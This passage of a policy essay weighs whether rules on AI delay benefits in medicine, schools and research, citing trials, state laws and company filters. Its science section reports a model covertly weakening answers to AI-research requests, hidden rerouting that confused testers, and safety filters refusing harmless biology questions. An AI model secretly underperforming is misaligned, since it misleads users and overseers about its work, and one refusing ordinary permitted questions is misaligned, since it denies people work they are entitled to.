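A maker must first determine whether its software is a medical device, which depends on the software's intended use. Software meant to diagnose or treat disease generally is one. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted several kinds, including administrative software and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle. It also exempted some programs that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can check the reasoning behind the advice. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify for this exemption.

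If the software is a device and the FDA has not exempted its type, the review it needs depends on its risk and novelty. Most AI devices resemble something already on sale and take the 510(k) route. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

The FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016 and 258 in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and the total has passed 1,500. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of them. Among devices with any clinical study, only 2.4% had data from a randomized trial. The growth in authorizations makes it hard to argue that review has stopped AI from reaching the market, but it doesn't show how long makers waited or how many never applied.

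Some of the most widely used tools get the least review. AI scribes generally count as administrative software. A general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't count as a medical device if its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosis or treatment, even though people ask it about their symptoms. Google puts an AI-written summary above the results of 84% to 92% of health searches. Stanford HAI also cites a test in which leading language models made 12 to 15 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases, mostly because they left out something important, such as a critical test. A stricter FDA could therefore considerably slow AI that reads scans without affecting the AI that most patients use first.

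### Europe and the American states

The European Union has regulated medical software under its Medical Device Regulation since 2021. Most diagnostic programs need a certificate from a "notified body", an organization that a national government has authorized to check products. The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need such a check as high-risk and adds requirements for training data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

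The Act, as passed in 2024, applies its high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of those duties. The duties have not yet begun under either timetable. They may have discouraged some investment in advance, but any wait for a certificate so far is due to the older device law.

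American states are moving faster. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and governors in 22 states had signed 33 into law by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, warned that a company facing 50 sets of rules may decide that small states are "not worth it". Patients there would lose tools that their legislators had never meant to ban. The prediction is plausible, but Anderson gave no example of a company that had pulled out, and his coalition promotes common standards for health AI.

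The number of laws is a poor measure of delay, because the laws do very different things. A rule that stops insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm doesn't keep diagnostic tools from patients, but a ban on a whole kind of treatment might keep AI tools from them.

### AI therapy

Illinois passed such a ban in August 2025. Nobody there may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and other support, but may not let it make treatment decisions on its own or talk to clients as a therapist would. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

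Five months earlier, researchers at Dartmouth College had published a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others waited for access. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and both groups improved more than the people who waited.

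Supporters of the ban can fairly say that the trial does not show chatbots are safe on their own. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed at risk, which a cheap app might not do. The trial was also small, so it could have missed rare disasters, and families have sued chatbot companies over suicides. When an FDA advisory committee discussed such products in November 2025, the agency had not authorized any mental health device based on generative AI.

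Critics of the ban can reply that many people with depression do wait for care. For someone who can't find or afford a therapist, a waiting list is the right comparison, and Therabot did well against it. The trial provides little evidence about people who would otherwise see a therapist. So the ban's drawbacks fall mainly on people with no other care, who also have the most to lose from a bad chatbot.

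More is known about the ban's effects on companies than on patients. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app built for mental health support, had closed to users in Illinois. The company told them that the law had banned apps like Ash but left the chatbots it was aimed at free to cause harm. The company had an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. People can still confide in general-purpose chatbots that are not offered as therapy. If they do so because the specialized app is gone, the ban may have moved them to something less safe. To find out, researchers would have to compare what people used and how they fared in Illinois and in similar states, before and after August 2025.

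The ban also makes no exception for a chatbot that does well in a trial. A lighter rule could have allowed chatbots with trial evidence and human monitoring, roughly the conditions of the Dartmouth team's test. To defend the full ban, its supporters need to show that this alternative would have allowed too much harm.

### Other causes of delay

Stanford HAI says that clearance "does not equal clinical adoption", because financial, operational and institutional barriers often follow. It doesn't estimate how much of the delay each barrier causes, though some of the cases above give a rough idea.

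AI scribes needed no device clearance, and 63% of the hospitals that use Epic's records had adopted them by 2025. Scribes save doctors a disliked chore and can pay for themselves. Northwestern Medicine reported a 112% return on its investment, with frequent users seeing about 11 more patients a month. These benefits may help explain the adoption that opponents of regulation might credit to the lack of review. A sepsis alarm may save lives without bringing in similar revenue. Epic's improved alarm spread more slowly than scribes did, although FDA review delayed neither.

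Poor integration also delays benefits. Clinicians used Penda's first version of AI Consult in only about 60% of visits, because they had to click a button to ask for advice. Penda's engineers then made the tool run automatically and spent months adjusting when it should interrupt. In early tests, it flagged more gaps in patients' histories than clinicians could realistically have fixed.

Staff distrust has similar causes. Newton, who opposes a slowdown, describes nurses marching in American cities against monitoring tools that they said flooded them with faulty alerts, and thinks hospitals were right to scale such tools back. Even Epic's second model, at the setting Wong and colleagues tested, was wrong about roughly three-quarters to seven-eighths of the patients it flagged, depending on the site, so nurses' distrust of alarms may come from experience.

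Doctors also worry about being sued. They might face a claim for following a wrong alert or for overriding a correct one. New rules that clarify liability could therefore speed up adoption rather than slow it.

Weak evidence may be the largest obstacle, because it contributes to several of the others. A review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, cited by Stanford HAI, found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. A hospital can't tell from an exam score whether a tool is worth buying. But the number of papers reporting prospective trials of AI for medical imaging rose from 417 in 2024 to 536 in 2025. Many hospitals would still want evidence before buying even if regulators stopped requiring it, though those that adopted Epic's first model evidently did not.

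### Doctors' loss of skill

If hospitals adopt AI quickly, doctors may get worse at working without it, and a short trial can miss this. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers before and after doctors there began using software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

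The study was not randomized, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. If the drop is real, its importance depends on how often doctors have to work without AI. A hospital that always has the software may still benefit overall, but one that loses it in a computer failure, or can no longer afford it, would be worse off than if it had never bought it.

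At Penda, by contrast, clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes that the AI flagged. At the start of the study by Korom and colleagues, 45% of visits in the AI group drew a red alert on the first draft of some part of the notes. By the end, 35% did. The difference may arise because AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down, whereas the colonoscopy software points to a growth while the doctor is still looking for it.

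Loss of skill also weakens the case for releasing software early and relying on doctors to report its faults. The FDA refused the exemption Harrison.ai requested partly because users may not notice when software misreads a scan, and radiologists who are out of practice at reading scans alone would notice less often.

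## Education: learning gains, learning losses and restrictions on use

The Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study had learned to find growths long before software began pointing them out, but a pupil who lets a chatbot solve every equation may never learn to solve one. A chatbot can also help, by explaining a step repeatedly to a pupil whose teacher has thirty others to look after. Randomized trials have found both learning losses and gains, and the result seems to depend partly on how the software responds when a pupil asks for the answer.

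### Answers and hints

In autumn 2023, researchers gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practiced, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help. Some classes practiced with only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a version that gave hints but not full solutions, and teachers had supplied it with the right answer and the usual mistakes for each problem.

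*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the hint version than without AI. But on the exam, pupils who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had no AI. According to an earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils without AI got about 32% of the exam marks, those who had used the plain chatbot 27%, and those who had used the hint version 32%.

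Pupils' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot answered correctly only about half the time. But the exam loss was about as large on problems where its reasoning usually failed as on other problems, so the researchers mainly blame copying rather than wrong answers. A more accurate model would not fix this and might make copying more tempting. Pupils who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less.

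In this trial, limiting what the chatbot would reveal raised practice scores further and removed most of the harm, although critics of AI rules often assume that a restriction gives up some benefit in exchange for safety. Requiring school chatbots to give hints instead of answers would therefore not have taken any benefit away from these pupils, and premise 2 of the case against regulation would be false for that rule.

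The trial doesn't show that such a rule is better than a ban. Pupils with the hint version did no better on the exam than pupils with no AI, so a ban would have protected their exam scores equally well. To provide the hints, teachers also had to prepare material for 57 problems. A law that required the same preparation for every homework question might leave schools with very few tools.

### Tutors that raised scores

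In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024), physics students at Harvard University learned more from an AI tutor than from a good class. Each of the 194 students had one lesson with the tutor at home and another in a class where they worked on problems instead of listening to a lecture. Half had the AI lesson first, and the groups swapped the next week. The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class.

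This tutor also had safeguards, as the researchers gave it step-by-step solutions and made it take students through problems one part at a time. They advise against using it to replace classes. The scores come from 142 AI lessons but 174 class sessions, so if less motivated students skipped the lesson at home, the tutor's advantage would look larger than it was. The draft says students learned "more than twice as much", while the abstract of the published article, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), says only "significantly more".

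The World Bank tried a cheaper approach in Benin City, Nigeria, described in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). It offered first-year senior secondary pupils, typically 15 years old, twelve 90-minute English sessions after school. Pairs of pupils shared a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot. Teachers supplied an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked around keeping pupils on task.

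After six weeks, pupils chosen by lottery for the sessions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those not chosen, a gain that would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The chosen pupils also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work.

Pupils in the comparison group had no extra sessions, so the gain may come partly from 18 more hours of supervised English. The trial can't show how the same hours with a textbook would have compared. Many of the 1,328 pupils in the lottery also missed the final test (36% of those offered the program and 50% of the others). The gain remained after the researchers corrected for this. San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the calculations for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure, but that cannot show what the missing pupils would have scored.

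De Simone and colleagues project that a full school year of the program would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, assuming that later sessions help as much as earlier ones. That seems far too optimistic, since structured tutoring by humans raises scores by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, according to a review cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

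Still, even the measured gain would be valuable for a school short of teachers, and a ban on general-purpose chatbots would have prevented it. The safeguards in Benin City were the prompts and a teacher in the room, so a rule based only on the product would have treated this program the same as the plain chatbot in Turkey.

### Students left to choose

Some students learn more with a chatbot even when it has no safeguards. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let some students use any AI tool and barred the rest from using AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

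In the students' chat logs, about 61% of AI users had the AI explain things, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Those who only had it do the work handed in much better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. Students chose how to use the tool, so other differences between them may explain part of this result. One reason the group as a whole gained while the Turkish pupils lost may be that few students only had the AI do the work.

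Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). They also found six experiments that steered some learners toward using AI as a tutor, which raised later test scores in four and made no clear difference in the other two. Microsoft sells AI to schools, but its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) warns that general-purpose chatbots without teaching safeguards can harm critical thinking.

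Better teaching may matter more than a better AI model. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which 770 high-school students learned to program in Python with a chatbot tutor. Using software to choose each student's next problem, instead of a fixed order, raised final exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* reports that GPT-4 did not produce significantly more learning than the weaker GPT-3.5 in university studies. If that holds for newer models, students would lose little if their school waited a year for the latest one, but a ban on all models could still deprive them of whatever benefits the older ones offer.

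### Bans in schools

New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, a month after Los Angeles banned it. By May, New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that both cities have since changed course again. In September 2026, Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 pupils from using generative AI on school devices for a year.

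New York's new moratorium also lasts a year but applies only through eighth grade, when pupils are about 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, according to the NYC Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities who need assistive technology, for multilingual learners and for career programs such as computer science. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. Up to 50,000 high-school students can join supervised pilots, including a math program that provides step-by-step coaching and has students explain their reasoning.

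One council member praised the moratorium for protecting children from "untested technology". That argument is stronger for New York's ban than for Los Angeles's. The pupils in the Turkish and Nigerian trials were high-school age and the Harvard students were older, so those results may not apply to a seven-year-old. The Los Angeles ban included high schools, where there is more evidence that a well-designed tutor can help.

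A rule that covers only pupils' use of AI would not address the risk from teachers' use. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish math trial, later ran an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. Sungu told FutureEd, an education think tank, that some teachers may be using AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own, and that the quality suffers.

Other governments have chosen different limits. Norway banned generative AI in primary schools in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*). Florida lets pupils use AI teaching tools directly only if their parents opt in (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). Unclear rules can also restrict more than lawmakers intend. Days before term began, New York City had not made clear which tools its ban covered (Chalkbeat,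 2026, *NYC's new school AI ban explained*), so a cautious teacher might have stopped using a permitted tool.

### Grading software and companion chatbots

As Stan points out, the European Union's AI Act mainly regulates AI that schools use on pupils rather than AI that pupils use themselves. It treats software that decides admissions, grades work or watches for cheating in exams as high-risk. It also bans software that reads pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A pupil who gets a wrong grade or a false accusation of cheating may never have agreed to the software, so there is a good case for checking it before schools use it.

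These duties need not delay a chatbot that only explains algebra. But the Act's high-risk category includes software that evaluates learning in order to steer it. The Python tutor did roughly this when it judged what students had mastered and chose their next problem. A European version might face the high-risk duties because of the feature that raised exam scores. Whether that would keep it from schools depends on how much the duties cost its maker.

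In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the broader AB 1064. Both bills dealt with "companion" chatbots, which act as friends or partners, and both followed reports and lawsuits about chatbots harming minors. SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other harms.

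Newsom feared that AB 1064 would keep minors from using conversational AI at all. This was a reasonable fear because a general-purpose chatbot that helps with homework can also act as a friend, and no company can easily prove that its chatbot would never say something dangerous. Supporters of the bill could answer that a company unable to meet the standard should not be selling to children, and that a reminder every three hours does little for a child in crisis.

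In September 2026 California added laws that penalize technology companies for harming children and let families opt out of school laptops, according to the Associated Press in *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). The penalties come after harm, so they don't directly keep a tutoring program out of a classroom, but a company that fears them may withdraw its program.

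### Poorer pupils

Families with money can get around a school ban on AI most easily, by hiring a tutor or paying for a chatbot at home, while a pupil who relies on the school's computers gets neither. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring on material from the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors. It counted a difference of up to a quarter of a standard deviation as equivalent, so one kind of tutor could still be noticeably better. But if free software is even roughly as good as a paid tutor, pupils who can't pay for tutoring lose the most from a ban.

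Florida's opt-in rule could have a similar effect. Pupils whose parents are too busy to return a form, or can't read it, would go without, even if the parents had no objection.

Supporters of bans also appeal to fairness. Schools with too few teachers have the strongest reason to use a cheap chatbot for lessons, but they also have the fewest staff to notice when it fails. Weaker pupils may also find it harder to tell whether an explanation is right. *Verified, not generated* (2026) calls this the "judgement burden" and argues that teachers can remove it by checking AI study materials before pupils see them. It cites an experiment in which an AI mentor helped stronger entrepreneurs in Kenya but left weaker ones worse off.

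In the Nigerian program, pupils at every level gained, but richer pupils and those with better earlier marks gained more. For many from poorer homes, the sessions were among their first experiences with a computer. Banning the program would have kept the gap between classmates smaller, but all of them would have known less English and been further behind pupils elsewhere who had private tutors. People who care most about how much poor pupils learn should therefore want the program, though those most concerned about gaps within a school might hesitate.

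Safeguards may ease that conflict. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning when it was not allowed to give answers. In Turkey, by contrast, both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice but not in the exam.

### Learning lost to a ban

None of these trials measured how a rule restricting AI affects learning. Any loss depends on what schools would have used without the rule. The plain chatbot in Turkey lowered exam scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the size of the average learning gain from AI in the studies that Contractor and Reyes reviewed.

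Suppose that, without a ban, half of a city's schools would have used good tutors that raise scores by 0.2, and half would have used plain chatbots that lower them by 0.2. The ban then leaves the city's average score unchanged, although half of its schools miss out on gains. If three-quarters would have picked the good tutors, the ban lowers the average by 0.1. Home use weakens the case for the ban, because pupils can still copy answers at home but lose the supervised sessions at school.

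Measuring the real loss in New York will be difficult because the ban covers every school up to eighth grade, leaving few similar classes in the city with ordinary access to AI. Researchers could compare the city with districts that have no ban, but those may differ in other ways. The city has promised a report on the effects of the moratorium and the pilots, but campaigners who support the ban complain that the city has set no metrics for judging the tools.

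The high-school pilots could still provide good evidence if the city chose classes by lottery from those that volunteered. But the math program is limited to 20 minutes a week, or 12 hours over a 36-week school year, whereas pupils in Benin City had 18 hours in six weeks. If the New York pilot finds no gain, that could mean either that the tutor doesn't work or that students didn't use it enough.

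## Scientific research: faster discovery and the limits placed on it

Mathematicians can build on a correct proof no matter who or what found it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

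General-purpose models have also begun to design proteins. Many modern medicines work by attaching to a target in the body, and designing something that attaches firmly is an early step in developing them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company gave its Mythos 5.1 model open-source protein-design tools and had two outside organizations test the resulting designs for 12 targets. Nearly half of the designs attached, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported similar work on five targets, in which specialized models also helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

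Delaying AI would deprive mathematicians of results straight away, because a proof is finished once it has been checked. A protein that attaches to its target still needs years of tests before it can become a medicine, so the harm to patients from a delay depends on how fast the rest of drug development moves.

### More papers on fewer topics

Piper (2026) observes in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* that people who defend AI to the public tend to talk about science. An early paper by an MIT doctoral student claimed that scientists with an AI tool had discovered 44% more materials than colleagues without it, but the paper was a fraud.

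In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years sooner. But teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior scientists, so its spread may leave fewer openings for newcomers.

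More productive scientists may simply take up AI sooner. The gap remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but those people may still have differed in ambition or funding.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22% less. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth (2026) takes these findings as a warning that AI may be narrowing science as a whole.

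The figures don't quite show that science narrowed. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and if scientists wrote them on top of their other work, science lost no topics. It would narrow only if AI drew people away from questions they would otherwise have studied. That is plausible, because AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. The study also left out mathematics and computer science, and most of its AI papers used methods older than today's chatbots.

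Still, the number of papers is a poor measure of how much knowledge would be lost by restricting AI. If many of the extra papers cover the same few topics, losing some of them would reduce knowledge less than it reduces the number of papers. Requarth also argues that the main obstacles to science are institutional. By one former official's estimate, American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration, and they receive their first major independent grant at an average age of 45. To the extent that these problems limit the speed of research, a rule on AI would slow discovery less than its critics fear.

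### Whom a strict rule would stop

Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao make a different argument against strict regulation. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, claim that it would now disproportionately stop good uses, such as faster research, without ending wasteful or malicious ones. Their reasoning seems to be:

1. AI tools are already in wide use, and nobody can withdraw them.
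2. People with good purposes would obey a strict rule, and people with bad purposes would not.
3. The rule would therefore mostly stop good uses.

They state the first step and the conclusion, but they only imply the second step and give no data for it. Whether the second step holds depends largely on where the model runs.

Klowden and Tao's argument is strong for models that anyone can download. Once a model is on someone's own computer, its maker can't see how they use it or take it back. If lawmakers ban the model, a criminal who already has a copy can keep using it, while a university laboratory will probably stop.

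A hosted model runs on a company's computers, so every request passes through them. A rule can therefore bind the company instead of its users, so it doesn't depend on criminals choosing to obey. A company can also cut off users without any new law, as in the case reported in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (September 2026).

In June 2026, the United States in effect tested a strict rule on hosted models. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and users did not regain access until July 1, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. For nearly three weeks, neither researchers nor people who wanted to misuse the models could use them. Malicious users could still turn to a downloadable model, so such a rule protects people only while hosted models are better than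 downloadable ones at the dangerous task.

A rule may be worth having even if most of the uses it stops are good. Suppose it prevents 1,000 experiments worth $10,000 each and one attack that would have cost $50 million. The lost experiments would have been worth $10 million in total, so people are $40 million better off.

Klowden and Tao doubt that the present, largely hands-off approach will lead to responsible use, and they want training and rules that discourage or ban concealed and harmful uses. They also note that much research can use smaller models on local computers instead of the most advanced ones. If so, a rule that covered only the most advanced models would spare much of the research they want to protect.

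### False alarms

Researchers already face limits set by companies rather than by law. Companies that host AI models check requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag anything dangerous. Dangerous requests are hard to identify in biology because the same research can be used to help or harm people, a problem known as dual use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the germ they want to stop. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Computer security has a similar problem because people look for the same software flaws whether they want to repair or exploit them.

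When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter stops mostly honest people. Suppose that 10 of every million queries are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then stops

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 malicious queries and 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 honest ones,

or about 1,050 honest queries for each malicious one. Catching every malicious query would barely change this, since the filter would still stop 1,000 honest queries for each one. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.15% of honest queries instead of 1%, it would stop about 160 for each malicious one.

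A company could also apply the filter only to dangerous topics. If all ten malicious queries were among 10,000 on one such topic, the original filter would block only 10 or 11 honest queries for each malicious one. But the honest users it blocked would include many researchers on that topic, who may lose the most from a blocked answer.

The ratio doesn't show whether the filter is too strict. If a false alarm wastes $1 of a researcher's time, the filter is worthwhile when stopping a malicious query prevents more than about $1,050 of expected harm. Stopping a query that would bring a capable group closer to a biological weapon could easily prevent more than that. Stopping a beginner's query might not, since Hong and colleagues (2026) found in a randomized trial that mid-2025 models made no significant difference to novices' success at core laboratory tasks.

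### Biologists and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic knowingly accepted many false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the system automatically sent certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic rerouted most biology and chemistry requests and told users when this happened.

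According to the news site Silicon Canals, reporters from The Verge and Business Insider found that the filter rerouted the question "What are mitochondria" and others about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, complained that it fired on essentially the first turn of new sessions.

The company defended the broad filter by saying that refining it first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. The broad filter therefore gave programmers and most other users access sooner, but it hindered biologists' work.

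In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and cut biology-related rerouting to a weaker model by about 85%. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users had already described harmless requests stopping their sessions mid-task. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most from the change. Fable 5 still rerouted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

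Anthropic's own scientists had fewer restrictions than outside users. The company's *Claude accelerates protein design* described results from its Mythos and Opus models while Anthropic was still blocking outside users from life-science research tasks in its most capable model. By November, vetted life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, a version with looser biology filters.

Restrictions on security researchers also eased somewhat in September, when Fable 5.1 came out with about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Researchers could now use the model to find software flaws, but not to write programs that exploit them. The company still rerouted requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

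Anthropic has published several figures on its filters, but none that would let an outsider redo the base-rate calculation. At launch, the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions, counting both correct and false alarms. The 85% and 60% figures show only how much rerouting fell. Anthropic also said that outside testers had found no universal way past its filters in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one. These test results don't show what share of malicious queries the filters miss.

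Averages can also hide a large loss to a few people. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the same model scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks with stricter safeguards and 75.3% with looser ones. The stricter safeguards lowered the overall score by only 0.7 percentage points, but they might block most of a virologist's work on a given day.

For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), two researchers asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample. This step helps laboratories find the DNA of the microbes causing an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 answered and scored 75%. Four downloadable models also answered, and two of them scored 85% at their highest setting. The comparison used only one question, and the researcher who wrote it also graded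 the answers.

If a hosted model refuses a question that a downloadable model answers just as well, both honest scientists and malicious users can switch, so the refusal does little to slow research or prevent misuse. A filter on a hosted model affects both most when that model is clearly better than anything people can download. Anthropic says this was true of Fable 5, which could give a malicious user abilities they "could not find anywhere else".

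Another of Fable 5's safeguards was harder for researchers to work around because they could not see it. When users asked for help developing advanced AI, the model deliberately weakened its answers without telling them, and AI researchers protested within hours of the launch, according to Fortune (2026). Scientists may rely on a weakened answer when a refusal would have led them to look elsewhere. By October, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed some of these requests among those that visibly switch to another model.

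Even visible rerouting can interfere with research on AI itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. Independent testers had to search the logs to learn whether they were measuring Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

### One drug from discovery to Phase 3

Even when nothing restricts the use of AI, a drug can take most of a decade to reach patients after its discovery. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. At the end of 2019, Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a promising target, then used generative AI to design the drug, a molecule that blocks TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from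 finding the target to choosing a candidate drug.

A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people then checked the drug's safety and how the body handles it. Next, a Phase 2a trial tested the drug for 12 weeks in 71 patients, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more air on average, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 milliliters.

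The company gave the first Phase 3 patient the drug on September 9, 2026. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports its plan for the remaining years, which gives this timetable:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the drug | end of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 months |
| Further laboratory work, Phase 1, Phase 2a and preparing Phase 3 | mid-2021 to September 2026 | about 5 years |
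| Recruiting 320 patients for Phase 3 | to November 2028 | 26 months |
| Finishing a year of treatment and analyzing results | to December 2029 | 13 months |
| Preparing the application | to March 2030 | 3 months |
| Regulator's review | to September 2030 | 6 months |

If all goes to plan, approval will come nearly eleven years after the target was discovered. Insilico says that choosing a candidate normally takes two and a half to four years, so by that estimate AI saved one to two and a half years. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that once a candidate is chosen, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

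A ban on AI in drug discovery might therefore have delayed rentosertib by one to two and a half years. The loss would be greater if, without AI, nobody had thought to target TNIK, which few drug developers had explored.

The regulator's review should take only six months, but regulators also require the trials, which take much longer. Any rules that called for good evidence would still require some of that time, since a company has to find enough patients with an uncommon disease and then wait to see how they do.

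### Shorter trials

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants regulators to prepare to approve drugs faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system. He argues that regulators require many stages of testing partly because they assume that candidates often fail or turn out to be unsafe. If AI produces more and better candidates, the old system will delay good drugs, much as critics said it did during the "drug lag".

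He suggests computer models could predict how a drug moves through the body, which doses to test and whether it is toxic. Regulators could also accept more "surrogate endpoints", early signs such as lung capacity that stand in for the result patients care about, such as survival. And they could allow "synthetic control arms", in which researchers compare treated patients with a simulated or historical group instead of recruiting people to take a placebo.

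A synthetic control arm might save a lot of time in a trial like rentosertib's. If half of the 320 patients would otherwise receive a placebo, the company could recruit only the other 160 and, at the same recruitment pace, finish 13 months sooner. But without random assignment, the comparison group may differ from the treated patients in ways nobody measured, as may have happened with the Johns Hopkins sepsis alarm.

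Predicting toxicity with AI carries a similar risk. Most of the later animal experiments on thalidomide did not reveal the birth defects, and an AI model trained on such experiments might miss them too. Amodei's proposal allows for this risk, since he wants regulators to set standards now and adopt the new methods once they work.

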